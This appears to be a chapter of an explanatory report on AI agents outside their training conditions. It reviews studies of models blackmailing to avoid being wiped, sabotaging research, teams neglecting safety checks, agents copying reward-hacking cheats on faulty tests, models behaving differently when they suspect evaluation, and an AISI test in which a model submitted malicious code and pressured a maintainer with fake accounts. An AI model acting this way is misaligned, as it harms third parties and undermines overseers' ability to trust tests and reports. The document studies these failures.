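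People found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, people preferred the sycophantic chatbot, but they were comparing it with one that told them they had behaved badly. People may want more agreement than a critical chatbot gives them and still dislike one that agrees too much. This would explain the complaints about the April update, but not why users in OpenAI's trial had liked it.

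## Language-model agents outside the conditions they were trained and tested in

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a program for running code, over many steps. It chooses an action, reads the result, and repeats this until it treats the task as finished. A chatbot leaves its user to decide what to do, but an agent acts itself, so its mistakes can do damage before anyone sees them. Each action also changes the situation in which the agent chooses the next one, so a long task can lead to situations that no tester set up.

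Researchers found in 2026 that good behaviour taught to an agent in one setting does not always carry over to others, that test results for one agent do not always hold for a team of agents, and that a model can behave differently in tests than in use. Developers have relied on the opposite assumption in each case.

### Safety training without tools

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a set of fictional dilemmas for agents. In one, a model working for a company learns from the company's email that an employee is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. Models from several developers sometimes responded to such dilemmas with blackmail.

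In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models did this. They considered whether safety training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour, whether training in other skills had encouraged it, and whether safety training had failed to cover the situations in which it occurred. They concluded that this lack of coverage was largely responsible. Nearly all of the safety training had used conversations without tools, which was enough while people mainly used the models for chat. In situations the training did not cover, the models probably fell back on what they had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction in which AIs turn on people.

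Several experiments support this diagnosis. In a dilemma about sabotaging cancer research, the model misbehaved much more often when the researchers gave the AI a name other than Claude, so its good behaviour was partly tied to that character. They also added irrelevant tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the old conversational exercises, and this alone made scores on the dilemmas improve somewhat faster during training.

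Further training in harmlessness also reduced misbehaviour, which is evidence against the idea that safety training had rewarded it. But that experiment left out most training in other skills, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of that training. Better data helped, but this does not prove that a lack of such data caused the problem.

### Training on cases like the test

The obvious fix was to train the model on similar dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues compared several training sets on Claude Sonnet 4. They measured its average rate of misbehaviour across three dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

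| Extra training data | Size (million tokens) | Misbehaviour in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI declines to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 30 | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with replies that discuss the AI's values | about 30 | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 | about 1% |
| An AI advises users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 | about 1% |

About 10,000 examples of correct behaviour in nearly the same situation made surprisingly little difference. Examples that also gave reasons for the behaviour worked much better. The advice set did as well as the largest set of dilemmas while using a small fraction of as much text, even though it contained only conversations in which the user had the dilemma.

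The researchers also ran a broader automated audit of the models' behaviour, in which the model trained on advice did best overall. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit. Anthropic had seen the same pattern in its product Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it trained on such dilemmas. The model almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods.

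A likely reason is that the training dilemmas shared the test's plot, in which an AI with a strong goal discovers an unethical way to achieve it. A model can improve its score by learning to recognise that plot and decline the unethical option, much as a classifier can recognise cows by the grass around them. This does not help in an audit with other plots, just as KataGo's practice on known attacks did not protect it from new ones. Training on cases like those in the test also means that a good score no longer shows how the model behaves in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

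The advice set avoids this problem because a model cannot learn the test's plot from it. But its replies were also better, because Claude had rewritten each one to fit its constitution, which is Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the improvement in the audit came from the unfamiliar format and how much from the better replies. The benefit of including reasons recalls Clancey's complaint that MYCIN's rules left them out.

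Documents about the constitution also helped, especially when the researchers added stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, the documents and stories together lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training (training a model to behave as its developers intend) "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, which showed that some training sets carry over much better than others. The May results came mainly from small and medium-sized models and a limited set of tests.

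*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides evidence that training fixes can carry over to new conditions. AI agents devised training methods against ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a held-out test, in audits with long conversations and on larger models. The agents had to improve results on several tests at once, which probably discouraged narrow fixes. But all ten problems already had public tests, so the experiment does not show that the approach would work on a problem nobody has identified.

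### One agent and a team of nine

Companies increasingly split large jobs among several agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams that did the same work. In one job, the agents used 400 synthetic patient records to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. The researchers tested the program on another 100 records, 28 of them sepsis cases. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The researchers asked for a program that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

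No program could do both. Catching 95% of the cases means treating at least 27 patients, so the average cost would be at least

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice. Each team had a manager, which divided the work into eight parts, and eight programmers, which could not message one another. All nine agents ran on the same Claude model. The table shows the average increase, in percentage points, in the share of sepsis cases the programs caught when the researchers changed this arrangement.

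| Change | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent instead of a team | +59.5 | +35.7 | +34.8 | +0.9 | +4.7 |
| Group chat | +54.2 | +15.9 | −2.8 | +0.3 | +6.3 |
| Safety document | +53.5 | +15.8 | +7.3 | +5.3 | +10.5 |
| Safety lead | +78.9 | +23.1 | +37.6 | +15.9 | −0.6 |
| Safety document and safety lead | +84.2 | +29.0 | +36.1 | +19.1 | +10.9 |

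Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, lost the most from working in a team. The best arrangement added 84.2 points, so the ordinary Mythos Preview team cannot have caught more than 15.8% of cases. The budget allowed for 14 treatments, and picking 14 patients at random would catch 14% of cases on average. The team's programs therefore did only slightly better than chance at most, which a wish to save money does not explain. This suggests that many of the programs barely worked.

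Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had another model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had run the complete program on real data, noticed that it was missing sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. Agents in teams generally did these things less often. Across all five models, the share of cases caught was 24.1 points higher for single agents than for teams, but the difference fell to 3.9 points after the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours.

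This is good evidence for the explanation, but it has two weaknesses. The researchers observed the three behaviours but did not control them, so something else may have caused both the lack of checking and the poor programs. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each program's score, which could have influenced its judgements even though it was told to support each one with a quotation.

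### Which remedies helped the teams

In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing up the work, and made one programmer the safety lead, with permission to change any file. The lead restored the checking that single agents did. The written requirements had little effect on checking, and probably worked by making the programmers more cautious.

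The researchers tried many other sensible ideas that did not reliably help. They had programmers review one another's work, added separate reviewers, and had the manager review everything. They also told reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system, and told every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety. Giving the responsibility to one agent worked better than giving it to all of them.

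The second job was to write a program that recommends 50 news articles from a collection in which half were misinformation and the most popular were mostly false. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between one agent and a team, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. So a developer could not have predicted a team's behaviour from tests of one agent, or even from the same team's results on another job. The three diffusion-of-responsibility behaviours accounted for 16% of the gap, compared with 84% in the sepsis job.

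The researchers also found that, in consulting work, teams of Opus 4.1 agents wrote proposals that another Claude model rated as less ethical than a single agent's. An independent ethics lead corrected this. The difference between teams and single agents was smaller for most newer models. In an earlier study published by Anthropic, teams and single agents gave almost entirely different solutions to a lending task, and the teams mostly chose higher profits and lower ethical standards.

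All of these experiments used Claude models, and both programming jobs had goals that were impossible to meet at the same time. The experiments show what teams may give up under pressure, but not how often teams cause harm in ordinary work.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents in a team can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test had the wrong expected answer, so correct code would always fail it. Agents were told not to write code that treats particular test inputs specially, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed or report the problem, or it could cheat by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer.

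Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them based on the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna. In many experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted it. The table combines gpt-5.6-luna results from several experiments.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
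| A cheat labelled as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had assessed, and nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning | 82% |
| A cheat without a label and a teammate's warning | 20% |

The automatic check relied on the unstated assumption that code which passes the tests is correct. When this was false, the check labelled cheating code as accepted and honest work as rejected, and other agents followed the labels. Agents also cheated without seeing an example. When Vaid told agents working alone that the check accepts any code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not told this.

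Vaid suggests that agents take the record as permission to cheat and also learn from it how to cheat. Changing the labels had a large effect even though the code stayed the same, which supports the role of permission. But many agents copied cheats labelled as rejected, presumably because they could learn from the code how to pass a test that no correct program could pass. An AI reviewer that rejects cheats therefore solves only part of the problem if it leaves them where other agents can read them.

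Warnings worked best before a cheat had been accepted. In one experiment without labels, a single cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning in the team's chat cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. A similar note in the shared record, above an honest agent's code, made almost no difference. Vaid recommends that systems accept code only after it passes further tests the agents cannot see.

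Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The cheating rate on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but stayed at 12% when honest agents posted warnings.

It is less clear how far the habit carries over to new tasks. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

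The effect also depended on the model. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for gpt-4.1, but only from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. These results do not support a general ranking of the companies' models, because Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

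### When a model suspects a test

Even a test of the right team on the right task may mislead if the model can tell it is a test. OpenAI's work on simulated conversations showed that a model can tell conventional tests from real use with very few mistakes. Whether this changes what the model does is a separate question.

Anthropic looks for such effects by examining a model's internal activity during its audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post by cheema (2026), discusses the results. In 43% of audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, the company's reviewing system found that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also examined a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release. *How AI systems are becoming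 harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that in nearly every case of one test, the model considered that someone might be checking its behaviour.

If suspicion changes behaviour, the rate of misbehaviour in a test is a mixture:

measured rate = s × rate when the model suspects a test + (1 − s) × rate when it does not

where s is the share of cases in which it suspects a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of test cases, and never when it suspects a test. If s is 40%, it misbehaves in about 1.7% of the cases it takes to be real. If s is 96%, it does so in 25% of them. (The figures are invented.) In the second case, only 40 of every 1,000 test cases reveal anything about how the model acts when it believes the situation is real, so a larger test of the same kind would be a slow way to find out.

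The calculation requires the two separate rates, and cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how suspicion changed the model's behaviour. Even the direction of the change is uncertain, since a model may behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

In July 2026, AISI saw worse behaviour in a test where Claude Mythos 5 was asked to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network while it had access to the real internet. AISI (2026) reports that in the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9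 of 43 runs. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then repeated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Its stated belief that it was in a test therefore does not fully explain its behaviour. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and recommend treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model says the situation is simulated.

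Testers can also lead an agent to believe wrongly that it is in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which a testing company told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had connected it to the internet, and Claude broke into real organisations' systems. The testers had assumed their test was isolated, so they did not protect the outside world from it.

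Ability scores can also mislead, because a model may score highly by finding a flaw in the test. Every model that AISI tested for cheating attempted it, and models did not reliably admit it when asked. Checking a model's written reasoning is becoming less useful as a safeguard, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better at such unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models.

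### Rapid progress on unfamiliar work

These failures occurred while agents were quickly getting better at work that wasn't designed to train or test them. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at first scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's announcement of the model, roughly twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

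The agents' large improvement on such varied work in 13 months is strong evidence that they are not confined to tasks very similar to their training. A system that followed only narrow patterns would be unlikely to improve so much. Ordinary failure is still common, however, since the best agent fell short of the professional standard on 58.7% of projects.

But the score counts all of those failures equally, whether the agent hands in a dull design or deletes the client's files. The index is also based on the finished work, so an agent could succeed on a project and still do something harmful along the way, such as using a password without permission.

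If an agent does serious damage in one project out of 10,000, a test with a few hundred projects will probably miss it. An increase in the success rate from 2.5% to 41.3% does not show whether serious damage has become more or less common. More capable agents may avoid some dangerous mistakes, but in the sepsis experiment the gap between one agent and a team was largest for the most capable model.

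A better score can also change how people use agents. If the rate of serious damage per project halves but people give agents ten times as many projects, the number of damaging incidents rises fivefold. Like Uber's safety operator in Tempe, people may also check the work less carefully as obvious mistakes become rarer.
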